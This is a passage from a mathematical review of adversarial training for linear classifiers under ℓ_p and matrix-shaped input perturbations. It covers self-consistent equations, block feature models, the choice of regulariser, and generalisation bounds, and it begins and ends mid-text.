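| $b$ | $\chi=(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)\,b$ | $V=1/(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)$ |
| $a$ | $\sqrt\rho\,\hat m=(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)\,a$ | $m=\rho\hat m/(\lambda+\hat V+\hat P)$ |

The last two rows use integration by parts for Gaussian variables, $\mathbb E[Z\,F(Z)]=\mathbb E[F'(Z)]$. In the $b$ row, for example, the derivative of the envelope at fixed $P$ is $\mathbb E[Z\,\partial_\omega\mathcal M]=b\,\mathbb E[\partial_\omega^2\mathcal M]=b\hat V/\alpha$. The dependence of $P$ on $b$ adds $b\hat P/\alpha$, with the same constant as before. The second row and the equation for $m$ together give the formula for $q$.

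Loureiro and colleagues worked out this dictionary for training without an attack, where correlated features require six scalars instead of four. *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training* (2022) draws a similar parallel between the CGMT and message passing, which both describe a large random system with deterministic equations. Vilucchio and colleagues also use the CGMT, for general $\ell_p$ attacks and penalties.

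The CGMT requires bounded sets, and the ridge penalty makes the weights easy to bound. For a non-negative loss, the trained weights satisfy $\frac\lambda2\|\hat w\|^2\le H(\hat w)\le H(0)=n\,g(0)$, so $q\le 2\alpha g(0)/\lambda$. The hinge and logistic losses have slopes of size at most 1, so $\|v\|\le\sqrt n$. Exchanging the minimum and maximum in the auxiliary problem still requires the limiting argument of Thrampoulidis, Abbasi and Hassibi.

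## Features that differ in how easily they are attacked

With independent standard Gaussian features and an $\ell_2$ attack, every feature varies by the same amount and is equally easy to attack. In a set of real images, a few directions vary a lot and most vary very little, so a perturbation that is negligible in one direction can swamp the signal in another. Tanner and colleagues extended the self-consistent equations to this case and found that adversarial training has a lasting effect on a classifier only when features of different kinds are available to it.

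### The block feature model

The $d$ features fall into groups, and group $\ell$ contains a fraction $\phi_\ell$ of them. Four numbers describe each group.

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $\psi_\ell$ | variance of each feature |
| $T_\ell$ | mean squared teacher weight, or relevance to the label |
| $\upsilon_\ell$ | exposure, or how freely an attacker can move these features |
| $\zeta_\ell$ | protection, or the exposure that training simulates |

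At test time the attacker may choose any perturbation with $\sum_\ell\|\delta_\ell\|_2^2/\upsilon_\ell\le\varepsilon_{\rm test}^2$, where $\delta_\ell$ is the part in group $\ell$. The dual norm of the weights is then $\sqrt{\sum_\ell\upsilon_\ell\|w_\ell\|_2^2}$. Training uses the same form of constraint, with $\zeta_\ell$ in place of $\upsilon_\ell$ and a separate budget $\varepsilon$. Tanner and colleagues compare defences that have the same average protection per feature.

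They call a feature useful if it correlates with the label, and robust if it still does so after an attack. These notions come from earlier work on neural networks, where Ilyas and colleagues proposed that image datasets contain predictive features that people cannot see and attackers can exploit. In the linear model both have formulas. Let $\rho_\ell=\phi_\ell\psi_\ell T_\ell$ be the contribution of group $\ell$ to the variance $\rho$ of the teacher's score. The usefulness and robustness of the group are

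$$U_\ell=\frac1{\sqrt d}\,\mathbb E\bigl[y\langle w_{\star\ell},x_\ell\rangle\bigr]=\sqrt{\frac2\pi}\,\frac{\rho_\ell}{\sqrt{\rho+\tau^2}},\qquad R_\ell=U_\ell-\varepsilon_{\rm test}\sqrt{\phi_\ell T_\ell\upsilon_\ell}.$$

Tanner and colleagues simulated four single-group datasets to see how the two properties affect the errors. They used the logistic loss, $\varepsilon_{\rm test}=0.2$, $\tau=0.05$ and an exposure of 1. The errors measured at $d=1000$, averaged over 20 runs, agreed well with the theory. The last two columns of the table give the limits for unlimited data.

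| Variance $\psi$ | Relevance $T$ | Usefulness | Robustness | Standard error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.80 | 0.51 | 0.016 | 0.223 |
| 0.5 | 8 | 1.60 | 1.03 | 0.008 | 0.223 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.66 | 0.016 | 0.112 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.60 | 1.31 | 0.008 | 0.112 |

Usefulness determines the limit of the standard error, because a stronger signal makes the label noise matter less. The robust error depends almost entirely on the variance. Robustness as defined is a slightly awkward guide to the robust error, since multiplying all the teacher weights by a constant changes $R$ without making an attack easier or harder. Tanner and colleagues label the second dataset "low robustness" and the third "high robustness", although the second has the larger $R$. The ratio $R/U$ matches their labels, at about 0.65 for the first two datasets and 0.82 for the others.

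### Structured features in the equations

In the isotropic equations, training pulls every weight towards zero with the same stiffness, $\lambda+\hat V+\hat P$. With structured features the stiffness differs between directions:

$$D=\lambda+\psi\hat V+\zeta\hat P .$$

The loss resists changes more strongly in directions where the inputs vary more, and the simulated attack adds stiffness in proportion to the protection. The trained weight in a given direction behaves like

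$$\hat w=\frac{\hat m\,\psi\,w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q\,\psi}\;\xi}{D},$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian. The summary statistics are averages over the joint distribution of $\psi$, $\zeta$, $\upsilon$ and $w_\star$ across directions:

$$m=\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\hat m\,\psi^2w_\star^2}{D}\Bigr],\qquad V=\mathbb E\Bigl[\frac{\psi}{D}\Bigr],\qquad q=\mathbb E[\psi\hat w^2],\qquad P=\mathbb E[\zeta\hat w^2],\qquad A=\mathbb E[\upsilon\hat w^2].$$

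The overlap $m$ and the squared length $q$ now weight each direction by its variance, so that they still describe the scores of fresh inputs. The formulas for $\hat m$, $\hat q$, $\hat V$ and $\hat P$ are the same as before. $A$ is new, but it does not feed back into the other equations. It measures the weights in the norm of the actual attacker, and it gives the attacker's reach in standard deviations of the score, $t=\varepsilon_{\rm test}\sqrt{A/q}$. (The theorem as printed has a surplus factor of the variance in $P$ and $A$.)

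The joint distribution matters because separate lists of variances, exposures and protections would not show whether the protected features are the exposed ones. These scalar averages are exact when the covariance, attack and defence matrices share their eigenvectors, as they do in the block model. Otherwise, $D$ is a matrix and traces replace the averages.

### How alignment affects the two errors

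At a fixed reach $t$, better alignment with the teacher lowers the standard error but raises the boundary error. Differentiating the error formulas with respect to $\kappa$, the correlation between the learner's score and the teacher's noisy score, gives the size of each effect:

$$\frac{\partial E_{\rm gen}}{\partial\kappa}=-\frac1{\pi\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}},\qquad \frac{\partial E_{\rm bnd}}{\partial\kappa}=\frac{1-e^{-t^2/(2(1-\kappa^2))}}{\pi\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}} .$$

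The attacker can still flip some of the inputs that better alignment corrects, so these inputs move from the standard error to the boundary error. At $\kappa=0.8$ and $t=0.5$, the increase in boundary error offsets 29 per cent of each small gain in standard accuracy, and at $\kappa=0.98$ it offsets 96 per cent.

The two derivatives sum to a negative number, so at fixed reach a worse angle never lowers the robust error. Tanner and colleagues describe the trade-off in adversarial training as a worse estimate of the teacher in exchange for a lower boundary error, but this exchange can lower the robust error only if it also shortens the attacker's reach.

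### One kind of feature

With a single group of features, training cannot change the reach, because every direction has the same variance and exposure, so $A/q=\upsilon/\psi$ for any weights. Shrinking all the weights made the regression model more robust, but it does not help a classifier, because the score and the attacker's influence on it shrink by the same factor.

That leaves the angle. The cosine between the learned and teacher weights is

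$$\frac1{\sqrt{1+\hat q/(\rho\,\hat m^2)}} .$$

Both $\hat q$ and $\hat m$ grow in proportion to $\alpha$, so $\hat q/\hat m^2$ falls like $1/\alpha$ and the weights align with the teacher for any training budget. Tanner and colleagues conclude that the standard and boundary errors at different training budgets differ only by terms of order $1/\alpha$. Their proof expands the self-consistent equations for large $\alpha$ and shows that the budget drops out of the leading term. (The rate requires some label noise. Without it, the angle itself falls like $1/\sqrt\alpha$ under adversarial training, and so does the standard error.)

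The published abstract presents this as a shortcoming of earlier models, in which adversarially trained classifiers no longer differ once data are plentiful. The criticism applies to isotropic features under $\ell_2$ attacks. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, an attack's reach depends on how the weights are spread over the features, and Taheri and colleagues found an effect that persists with plentiful data even without groups.

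### Two kinds of feature

Suppose now that group 1 is more robust than group 2, meaning that $\upsilon_1/\psi_1<\upsilon_2/\psi_2$. With unlimited data the noise in the weights vanishes, and training multiplies the teacher weights in each group by a constant. The predictions depend only on the ratio $s$ of the two constants. For a fixed regulariser it is

$$s=\frac{\hat V+\hat P\,\zeta_2/\psi_2}{\hat V+\hat P\,\zeta_1/\psi_1}.$$

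Ordinary training has $\hat P=0$ and gives $s=1$, so the classifier recovers the teacher's direction. Adversarial training with uniform protection gives $s>1$ if group 1 has the larger variance, so the classifier relies more on the robust features than the teacher does.

The squared reach is $\varepsilon_{\rm test}^2$ times a weighted average of $\upsilon_1/\psi_1$ and $\upsilon_2/\psi_2$, with weights $\rho_1s^2$ and $\rho_2$, so it falls as $s$ rises. Alignment with the teacher is best at $s=1$ and gets worse on either side. The table gives an example with groups of equal size, variances 5 and 0.2, equal teacher weights, an exposure of 1, no label noise and a test budget of 0.2.

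| Ratio $s$ | Standard error | Boundary error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.099 | 0.099 |
| 1.5 | 0.021 | 0.065 | 0.086 |
| 2 | 0.031 | 0.054 | 0.086 |
| 3 | 0.042 | 0.048 | 0.089 |
| fragile group dropped | 0.063 | 0.042 | 0.105 |

Tanner and colleagues study the effect of moving a small amount of protection from one group to the other. They start from uniform protection and a uniform attack, and use the implicit function theorem to expand the solution of the equations in the size of the shift. Moving protection to the less robust group raises $s$, as long as the accompanying changes in $\hat V$ and $\hat P$ do not cancel the effect. The boundary error then falls and the standard error rises.

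Whether the total falls depends on which change is larger. Write $u=\sqrt{A/q}$, so that $t=\varepsilon_{\rm test}u$, and let primes denote rates of change as the protection moves. The robust error falls if

$$2\,\varepsilon_{\rm test}\,|u'|\,\varphi(t)\,\Phi\Bigl(\frac{\kappa t}{\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}}\Bigr)\;>\;\frac{|\kappa'|\,e^{-t^2/(2(1-\kappa^2))}}{\pi\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}} ,$$

where $\varphi$ and $\Phi$ are the standard Gaussian density and cumulative distribution function. The left side is the gain from a shorter reach and the right side is the cost of a worse angle. In the example the condition holds up to $s\approx1.75$. It generally fails for very weak attacks, since the left side vanishes with $\varepsilon_{\rm test}$ and the right side does not. (The printed proposition gives the extra protection to the more robust group and has the final inequality the wrong way round. The coefficients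 in its own proof lead to the version here.)

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies a similar division of features in neural networks, where the robust features are sparse and the fragile ones are dense. It proves that standard training by gradient descent mainly learns the fragile features. Adversarial training strengthens the robust features and suppresses the fragile ones. In the linear model with unlimited data, by contrast, standard training gives fragile features exactly the teacher's weight rather than favouring them, but even that weight is too large for a classifier under attack.

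### Three ways to spend the protection

In their main experiment, Tanner and colleagues used the variances and teacher weights from the previous table, with slight label noise. They compared protecting the robust and fragile groups in the ratios 2:1, 1:1 and 1:2. They normalised the matrices by their traces and again simulated at $d=1000$ with 20 runs per point.

With many examples per weight, protecting the fragile features gave the lowest robust error and the highest standard error. Uniform protection gave only slightly higher robust error. Protecting the robust features left a high boundary error because the model still gave the fragile features considerable weight. When examples were scarce, this defence increased the boundary error. Tanner and colleagues repeated the comparison with a simulated attack that takes a single gradient step and requires less computation. The three defences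 ranked in the same order, with slightly larger gaps between them.

The formula for $s$ explains why uniform protection does so well. The effect of protection depends on its ratio to the variance. The variances differ by a factor of 25, so under a uniform defence this ratio is already 25 times larger for the fragile group. Doubling or halving that factor changes comparatively little.

By the formula, both errors depend on the defence only through $s$ when there are two groups and unlimited data. Each of the three defences can reach the best value of $s$ at some training budget, so their lowest robust errors are the same. Protecting the fragile group reaches this value with a smaller budget, which is an advantage only when the budget is fixed rather than tuned.

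In this experiment, the fragile features supply only about 4 per cent of the variance of the teacher's score, so a classifier loses little by ignoring them.

Realistic datasets have many more than two kinds of feature, and the eigenvalues of their covariance matrices often follow a power law. Tanner and colleagues modelled this by putting each feature in its own group, giving the $\ell$-th feature a variance proportional to $\ell^{-\beta}$, and using uniform attack and protection. The errors at large $\alpha$ did not depend on $\beta$ without adversarial training if total usefulness was held fixed, but the robust error fell as $\beta$ rose when the model was adversarially trained.

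This happens because a steep spectrum has many directions that the model can ignore with little loss of accuracy. For $\beta=1.5$, $d=1000$ and equal teacher weights, the 900 directions with the lowest variance contain 90 per cent of the squared length of the teacher weights, which an attacker exploits, but only about 5 per cent of the variance of the score. The theorem does not cover these curves, which use the finite spectrum at $d=1000$, because a few directions hold most of the variance and the normalised spectrum has no useful limit.

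### Checks on image data

Tanner and colleagues looked for the same pattern in two standard small-image datasets. From CIFAR-10, they took two of the ten classes and kept the first 2,500 principal components, the directions of greatest variance. From FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, they kept 500 components and separated odd-numbered from even-numbered classes. They used a trained classifier to estimate each component's robustness, split the components at a cutoff, and attacked either all of them or only those on one side.

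| Attacked components | Error, CIFAR-10 | Error, FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.2225 | 0.0396 |
| robust only | 0.2230 | 0.0427 |
| fragile only | 0.2645 | 0.0595 |
| all | 0.2645 | 0.0635 |

On CIFAR-10, the fragile components account for the whole effect of the attack. Tanner and colleagues chose the cutoff so that these components would explain most of the boundary error, which makes the result weaker evidence, but it does confirm that such a cutoff exists.

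They then protected only the fragile components, either uniformly, in proportion to each component's variance, or in inverse proportion to it. They judged the uniform and inverse defences to work well compared with the proportional one. On CIFAR-10, the standard error was 0.195 with the uniform defence, 0.197 with the inverse and 0.221 with the proportional. The undefended classifier had a standard error of 0.2225, so all three defences improved accuracy on clean images.

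The propositions do not predict that improvement because they describe the limit of plentiful data. Two CIFAR-10 classes have at most 10,000 training images, or four per component. At that ratio, a defence can also help by making the weights fit less noise. On FashionMNIST, the standard error was about 0.039 for every defence.

### Attacks that cost nothing to defend against

Some attacks involve no trade-off at all. Consider an attacker who can move inputs only along one direction $v$, and split it into a part along the teacher weights and a perpendicular part, $v=w_\star+h$ with $\langle w_\star,h\rangle=0$. The attacker's influence on the score is proportional to

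$$|\langle\hat w,v\rangle|=|\langle\hat w,w_\star\rangle+\langle\hat w,h\rangle| .$$

Training can remove the second term by protecting the direction $h$, which pushes $\langle\hat w,h\rangle$ towards zero. This need not reduce accuracy, because the teacher's weights have no component along $h$. With isotropic features it even improves the estimate, since any component of $\hat w$ along $h$ is an error.

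In the first term, by contrast, $\langle\hat w,w_\star\rangle$ equals $md$ for isotropic features, where $m$ is the overlap, and the attacker's reach is then proportional to the cosine of the angle between the learned and teacher weights. To halve the reach from its value at perfect alignment, that angle would have to be 60 degrees, which gives a standard error of one third even without label noise.

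The theorem requires attack and defence matrices that do not depend on the particular teacher vector, so the corresponding experiments used directions aligned with the teacher or orthogonal to it only on average. At $\alpha=100$, with the training defence matched to the attack, Tanner and colleagues found the expected contrast. Against the orthogonal attack, a larger training budget barely raised the standard error, and a large enough budget brought the boundary error to zero. Against the aligned attack, the robust error was lowest at a single intermediate budget, which a practitioner would have to find by cross-validation.

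### Adversarial training and explicit regularisation

Since the simulated attack mostly adds stiffness, one might ask whether adversarial training of a classifier is anything more than regularisation. For the squared loss, the adversarial objective splits exactly into squared residuals and penalties. For the logistic loss, Tanner and colleagues expand the training objective for a small budget and arrive at

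$$\sum_{i=1}^n g\Bigl(\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\sqrt d}\Bigr)+\tilde\lambda_1\sqrt{w^\top\Delta w}+\tilde\lambda_2\,w^\top\Delta w ,$$

where $\Delta$ is the defence matrix, with the protections $\zeta$ on its diagonal in the block model. They separate the training points that the simulated attack pushes to the wrong side of the boundary, and expand the loss at those points to second order around a margin of zero, $g(t)\approx\log2-t/2+t^2/8$. If there are $n_-$ such points, this gives $\tilde\lambda_2=\varepsilon^2n_-/(8d)$. The coefficient $\tilde\lambda_1$ is of first order in $\varepsilon$ and also depends on the margins of these points.

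Unlike an $\ell_1$ penalty, the square-root term does not favour weights that are exactly zero. Both penalties act most strongly in the protected directions. One can also design an explicit regulariser to suit the attack, and Vilucchio and colleagues study which norm it should use.

When Tanner and colleagues minimised this approximate objective with fixed values of $\tilde\lambda_1$ and $\tilde\lambda_2$, the learning curves qualitatively resembled those of adversarial training, although the problem was numerically less stable. The expansion omits the effect of the attack on points that stay on the correct side, and holding the coefficients fixed ignores their dependence on the trained weights.

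With isotropic features, the stiffness from the attack is an ordinary ridge penalty, but under the logistic loss the training budget still matters when $\lambda$ is tuned, because the attack also introduces a shift $c=\varepsilon\sqrt P$ inside the loss. A training point with clean margin $z$ pulls on the logistic classifier with force $1/(1+e^{z-c})$. Raising $c$ from 0 to 1 increases this force from 0.12 to 0.27 at $z=2$, but only from 0.88 to 0.95 at $z=-2$. The attack therefore gives relatively more influence to examples that the classifier already gets right, which a ridge penalty does not do directly. The hinge loss is an exception, because rescaling the weights absorbs the shift.

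## Choosing the regulariser to match the attack

Most of the classification results so far pair the attack with a ridge penalty, whatever norm the attacker uses. Vilucchio and colleagues let the attack and the penalty vary independently and ask which combination gives the lowest robust error. In their main model the attacker perturbs inputs within an $\ell_p$ ball, and training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^n g\!\left(\frac{y_i\langle w,x_i\rangle}{\sqrt d}-\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}\right)+\lambda\sum_{j=1}^d|w_j|^r,\qquad P=\frac1d\sum_{j=1}^d|w_j|^{p^*},$$

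where $\tilde\varepsilon$ is the rescaled budget, which stays fixed as $d$ grows. The features are independent standard Gaussians, and the teacher weights are independent draws from a distribution with mean zero and variance $\rho$.

### Two penalties on each weight

If $P$ were known, every training point would have the same fixed shift $c=\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$ in its loss. Training would then be an ordinary problem with a constraint on $\sum_j|w_j|^{p^*}$, and a multiplier $\hat P$ turns the constraint into a second penalty. Both penalties are sums over coordinates. In the proportional limit, each weight therefore behaves like the solution of its own scalar problem:

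$$\hat w=\arg\min_w\Bigl\{\tfrac12\hat V w^2-h\,w+\lambda|w|^r+\hat P|w|^{p^*}\Bigr\},\qquad h=\hat m\,w_\star+\sqrt{\hat q}\,\xi ,$$

where $\xi$ is a standard Gaussian. This is a proximal operator with two penalties, one from the regulariser and one from the attack. It gives the summary statistics

$$m=\mathbb E[w_\star\hat w],\qquad q=\mathbb E[\hat w^2],\qquad P=\mathbb E|\hat w|^{p^*},\qquad V=\mathbb E[\xi\hat w]/\sqrt{\hat q}.$$

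The equations for $\hat m$, $\hat q$ and $\hat V$ keep their form from the replica calculation, with the new shift $c$. A different regulariser changes only the scalar problem for the weights, and any convex penalty that is a sum over coordinates can replace $|w|^r$.

Under an $\ell_\infty$ attack $p^*=1$, and two choices of $r$ give explicit solutions:

$$r=2:\ \ \hat w=\frac{\mathrm{soft}(h;\hat P)}{\hat V+2\lambda},\qquad\qquad r=1:\ \ \hat w=\frac{\mathrm{soft}(h;\lambda+\hat P)}{\hat V}.$$

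With the ridge penalty, the attack alone sets the threshold below which a weight becomes zero, whereas $\lambda$ raises that threshold with the $\ell_1$ penalty. Whenever $r=p^*$, $\lambda$ and $\hat P$ matter only through their sum.

### The strength of the attack's penalty

The value of $\hat P$ follows from making the limiting objective stationary in $P$. The objective contains $-P\hat P$ and, from the loss, $\alpha\,\mathbb E\,\mathcal M(y,\omega)$, where $\mathcal M$ is the Moreau envelope of the shifted loss. Only the shift depends on $P$, so the envelope's derivative is $-g'$ times the derivative of $\tilde\varepsilon P^{1/p^*}$. Since $-g'=yf$, where $f$ is the proximal residual, and $1/p^*-1=-1/p$,

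$$\hat P=\frac{\tilde\varepsilon\,\alpha}{p^*}\,P^{-1/p}\;\mathbb E[y f].$$

The gradient of the original objective provides a check that needs no limit. At a minimiser, the norm inside the loss pulls each non-zero weight towards zero with force

$$\tilde\varepsilon\,\alpha\,P^{-1/p}\Bigl(\frac1n\sum_i(-g_i')\Bigr)|w_j|^{p^*-1},$$

and a penalty $\hat P|w_j|^{p^*}$ pulls with force $p^*\hat P|w_j|^{p^*-1}$. Equating the two gives the same constant.

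Vilucchio and colleagues print a factor $p^*$ where this derivation gives $1/p^*$. The two agree for $\ell_\infty$ attacks, which most of their figures use, but for $\ell_2$ attacks the printed constant is four times too large.

For $\ell_\infty$ attacks the factor $P^{-1/p}$ equals 1, which gives the same kind of $\ell_1$ penalty as for the Gaussian clusters.

### The norm inside the loss

Vilucchio and colleagues handle the dual norm inside the loss as Tanner and colleagues did for the ridge penalty. They fix $P$ and $\hat P$ and apply the theorem of Loureiro and colleagues, then optimise the resulting limit over $P$, $\hat P$ and six other scalars to obtain the self-consistent equations.

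The step that exchanges minima and maxima needs repair because it relies on the claim that the objective is concave in $P$. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack the objective is convex in $P$, because the shift is linear in $P$ and the loss is convex. One can avoid the problem by fixing $P$ first and requiring only $\sum_j|w_j|^{p^*}\le dP$. The inequality is enough because a smaller $P$ never raises the loss. For fixed $P$ the problem is convex in $w$ and linear in $\hat P\ge0$, so the optimisations over $w$ and $\hat P$ can be exchanged, with the minimisation over $P$ done last.

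### Scarce data

Vilucchio and colleagues compared $\ell_r$ penalties with $r=1$, $2$ and $3$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack with $\tilde\varepsilon=0.2$, using the logistic loss, no label noise and the best $\lambda$ for each curve. With few examples per weight, the $\ell_1$ penalty had the lowest robust error. Its advantage came from the boundary error, which tended to zero as $\alpha \to 0$ only for $r=1$. Simulations at $d=1000$ with ten random datasets per point supported the theory.

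Their explanation assumes that each summary statistic is a power of $\alpha$ and reads the exponents off numerical solutions. For $r=1$, a counting argument gives the same conclusion directly. The training objective then depends on $w$ only through the $n$ training scores and $\|w\|_1$. Among all weights with the same scores, training selects those with the smallest $\ell_1$ norm, which is a linear programme, and for Gaussian inputs its solution has at most $n$ non-zero entries. A vector with $n$ non-zero entries satisfies $\|w\|_1\le\sqrt n\,\|w\|_2$, so the attacker's reach, in standard deviations of the score, is

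$$t=\tilde\varepsilon\,\frac{P}{\sqrt q}\le\tilde\varepsilon\sqrt\alpha .$$

At $\alpha=0.01$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.2$, the attacker can reach at most 1.6 per cent of inputs. The exponents fitted at $\tilde\varepsilon=0.3$ and $\lambda=0.001$ agree with this bound, with $P/\sqrt q$ falling as $\alpha^{0.51}$.

A ridge penalty does not produce such sparse weights. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the threshold $\hat P$ is at most $\tilde\varepsilon\sqrt\alpha$ times the noise level $\sqrt{\hat q}$, so almost every weight is nonzero when $\alpha$ is small. For any fixed $r>1$, the regulariser then dominates the scalar problem and $|\hat w|$ is proportional to $|h|^{1/(r-1)}$, where $h$ is almost pure Gaussian noise. The table gives the resulting limits as $\alpha$ tends to zero, with the boundary error calculated for $\tilde\varepsilon=0.2$.

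| Exponent $r$ | Cosine with the teacher, relative to ridge | $P/\sqrt q$ | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.073 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.063 |
| 1.5 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.046 |
| 1.25 | 0.62 | 0.29 | 0.023 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The $\ell_1$ penalty limits how far the attack can shift the model's output, but it gives a worse estimate of the teacher. In the fits of Vilucchio and colleagues, as $\alpha$ decreases, the cosine between the estimate and the teacher falls as $\alpha^{0.91}$ for $r=1$ and as $\alpha^{0.50}$ for $r=2$ and $r=3$.

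The $\ell_1$ penalty has limited practical value at the smallest $\alpha$. The standard error tends to one half for every penalty, so the robust error tends to 0.563 with ridge and to 0.5 with $\ell_1$. A classifier that ignores its input and always predicts $+1$ also has a robust error of 0.5. The choice of penalty matters more once there are enough examples to beat that baseline.

### From ridge to the dual norm

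For small $\alpha$ and $\tilde\varepsilon$ the two effects combine into one formula. Let $a_r$ be the relative cosine in the table and $b_r$ the limit of $P/\sqrt q$. Without label noise, the cosine with a ridge penalty is about $\sqrt{2\alpha/\pi}$, and to leading order

$$E_{\rm rob}\approx\frac12-\frac1{\sqrt{2\pi}}\Bigl(\frac2\pi\sqrt\alpha\;a_r-\tilde\varepsilon\,b_r\Bigr).$$

The best $r$ depends on the ratio $\tilde\varepsilon/\sqrt\alpha$, so halving the number of examples changes it as much as strengthening the attack by a factor of $\sqrt2$. With $\tilde\varepsilon=0.2$, ridge beats the constant classifier only for $\alpha$ above about 0.06. At $\alpha=0.1$, the approximate robust error is 0.483 with ridge and 0.471 with the best $r$, about 1.4.

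This agrees with the results that Vilucchio and colleagues computed from the full equations for a range of budgets and values of $\alpha$. The $\ell_1$ penalty did better than ridge at large budgets and small $\alpha$, and worse at small budgets and large $\alpha$. The differences ranged from roughly 10 percentage points in favour of $\ell_1$ to 4 in favour of ridge.

At $\alpha=1$, they varied $r$ between 1 and 3 for budgets from 0.01 to 0.6, again tuning $\lambda$. The best exponent moved smoothly from 2 to 1 as the budget grew, so for intermediate budgets neither ridge nor $\ell_1$ was optimal. The leading-order formula suggests why the exponent doesn't jump. The alignment $a_r$ peaks at $r=2$, where a small change in $r$ barely affects it, while $b_r$ falls at a steady rate as $r$ decreases. Even a small budget therefore moves the best exponent slightly below 2.

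Vilucchio and colleagues attribute the success of ridge at small budgets to the Gaussian data, but it also depends on the distribution of the teacher weights. If the weights are Gaussian, the best estimate of $w_\star$ from $h$ is a multiple of $h$, which is what ridge returns. If most of them are zero, soft thresholding can do better even without an attack.

For attacks in other norms, the best exponent also moved towards $p^*$. For an $\ell_{3/2}$ attack, where $p^*=3$, it approached 3 at $\alpha=0.1$ as the attack budget grew. Fixing $\lambda$ at $10^{-4}$ instead of tuning it did not change the pattern for $\ell_\infty$ attacks.

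These comparisons use the same budget in training and testing, which puts ridge at a disadvantage. In the small-$\alpha$ approximation, the best weights under an $\ell_\infty$ attack are a soft-thresholded $h$. Training with a ridge penalty already produces weights of this form, and a larger training budget raises the threshold. At $\alpha=0.1$ and a test budget of 0.2, ridge with a training budget of about 3.2 would give a robust error of 0.469, slightly lower than the error with the best exponent. The best training budget also usually exceeded the test budget in the Gaussian-cluster results of Taheri and colleagues. Part of the advantage of the $\ell_1$ penalty may therefore disappear once the training budget is tuned as well.

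A test on real images ranked the penalties as expected, but it is weak evidence. Vilucchio and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate the digits 0 and 1 in MNIST under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, with $\lambda=0.001$, and $r=1$ gave the lowest robust error. All the errors were around 1 per cent or less on 1,000 test images, so the number of misclassified images differed by only a few between penalties.

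### Attacks shaped by a matrix

The second model allows some directions to be easier to attack than others. The attacker may choose any perturbation with $\delta^\top\Sigma_\delta\,\delta\le\varepsilon^2$, so the dual norm of the weights is $\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_\delta^{-1}w}$. The regulariser is $\frac\lambda2w^\top\Sigma_ww$. When these matrices and the feature covariance share their eigenvectors, only the stiffness changes from the equations for structured features:

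$$D=\lambda s+\psi\hat V+\upsilon\hat P .$$

In a given direction, $\psi$ is the variance of the features, $s$ the eigenvalue of $\Sigma_w$, and $\upsilon$ the exposure, which is the inverse of the eigenvalue of $\Sigma_\delta$. The dual penalty has $s=\upsilon$, and $\lambda$ and $\hat P$ again merge. (The theorem defines $P$ with $\Sigma_\delta$ where the stated attack requires its inverse. Tanner and colleagues constrain the attack with the inverse matrix, and for their convention the printed formula is right.)

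Vilucchio and colleagues tested this with two equal groups of features with the same variance and equally important teacher weights. The eigenvalues of $\Sigma_\delta$ were in the ratio 1 to 2.5, which made the first group easier to attack. They compared three penalties: $\Sigma_w=\Sigma_\delta^{-1}$, plain ridge, and $\Sigma_w=\Sigma_\delta$. The dual penalty $\Sigma_\delta^{-1}$ had the lowest robust error at budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and its advantage grew with the budget. Simulations at $d=1000$ with ten seeds agreed.

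A further experiment used a ratio of 1 to 5 and moved $\Sigma_w$ in steps from $\Sigma_\delta$ to $\Sigma_\delta^{-1}$, at $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.001$. The robust error fell as $\Sigma_w$ moved towards $\Sigma_\delta^{-1}$. The sweep stopped at this dual penalty, so it does not show whether an even more uneven penalty would reduce the error further.

The small-$\alpha$ approximation suggests that the best penalty depends on the classifier's robust error. For equal variances, this penalty has eigenvalues $s=\mu+\nu\upsilon$ with $\nu>0$, a combination of ridge and the dual penalty. The coefficient $\mu$ is positive when the robust error is below one half, zero when it equals one half, and negative above that. For a useful classifier, the best penalty should therefore lie between ridge and the dual norm, as in the $\ell_\infty$ case. With the 1-to-5 ratio and $\Sigma_\delta$ scaled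 to an average eigenvalue of 1, the approximate robust error at $\alpha=0.1$ is 0.473 for ridge and 0.466 for the dual penalty. The best ratio of penalties, about 2.7, gives 0.465, so the dual penalty is close to optimal in this example.

### What a uniform bound predicts

The advice to penalise the dual norm is older than the exact theory. Awasthi, Frank and Mohri (2020), in *Adversarial Learning Guarantees for Linear Hypotheses and Neural Networks*, reached it by bounding the Rademacher complexity of linear classifiers under attack. For unnormalised scores $\langle w,x\rangle$ and all weights with $\|w\|_r\le W$, they prove that the complexity is at most

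$$\text{complexity without attack}+\frac{\varepsilon W}{2\sqrt n}\,\max\bigl(1,\;d^{\,1/p^*-1/r}\bigr).$$

The proof starts from the formula for the worst margin, $y\langle w,x\rangle-\varepsilon\|w\|_{p^*}$. The complexity is then the average over random signs of a maximum over $w$. Splitting this maximum into two gives one term for the clean score and one for the norm. The last factor in the bound is the largest dual norm of a vector with unit $\ell_r$ norm. For an $\ell_\infty$ attack, this factor is $\sqrt d$ if $r=2$ and 1 if $r=1$. Awasthi and colleagues also prove a lower bound with the same dependence on dimension, so a sharper proof could not remove the factor.

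For matrix-shaped attacks, Vilucchio and colleagues derive a similar bound. They compare classes just large enough to contain a given teacher, and the attack term is smallest for every teacher only if $\Sigma_w$ is proportional to $\Sigma_\delta^{-1}$. They leave out the complexity without an attack, which also depends on $\Sigma_w$. This helps explain why the dual penalty is the best choice at every budget according to the bound, but mainly under strong attacks according to the exact equations.

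The exact equations require Gaussian features, a specified teacher and the proportional limit, but they give the error of the classifier that training returns. The bounds need none of these assumptions and hold simultaneously for every classifier in the class.

A numerical example shows how much is lost through this generality. Let $d=1000$, $n=100$ and $\tilde\varepsilon=0.2$ under an $\ell_\infty$ attack, and let each class be just large enough to contain a teacher with standard Gaussian weights. With the scores divided by $\sqrt d$, the terms are as follows.

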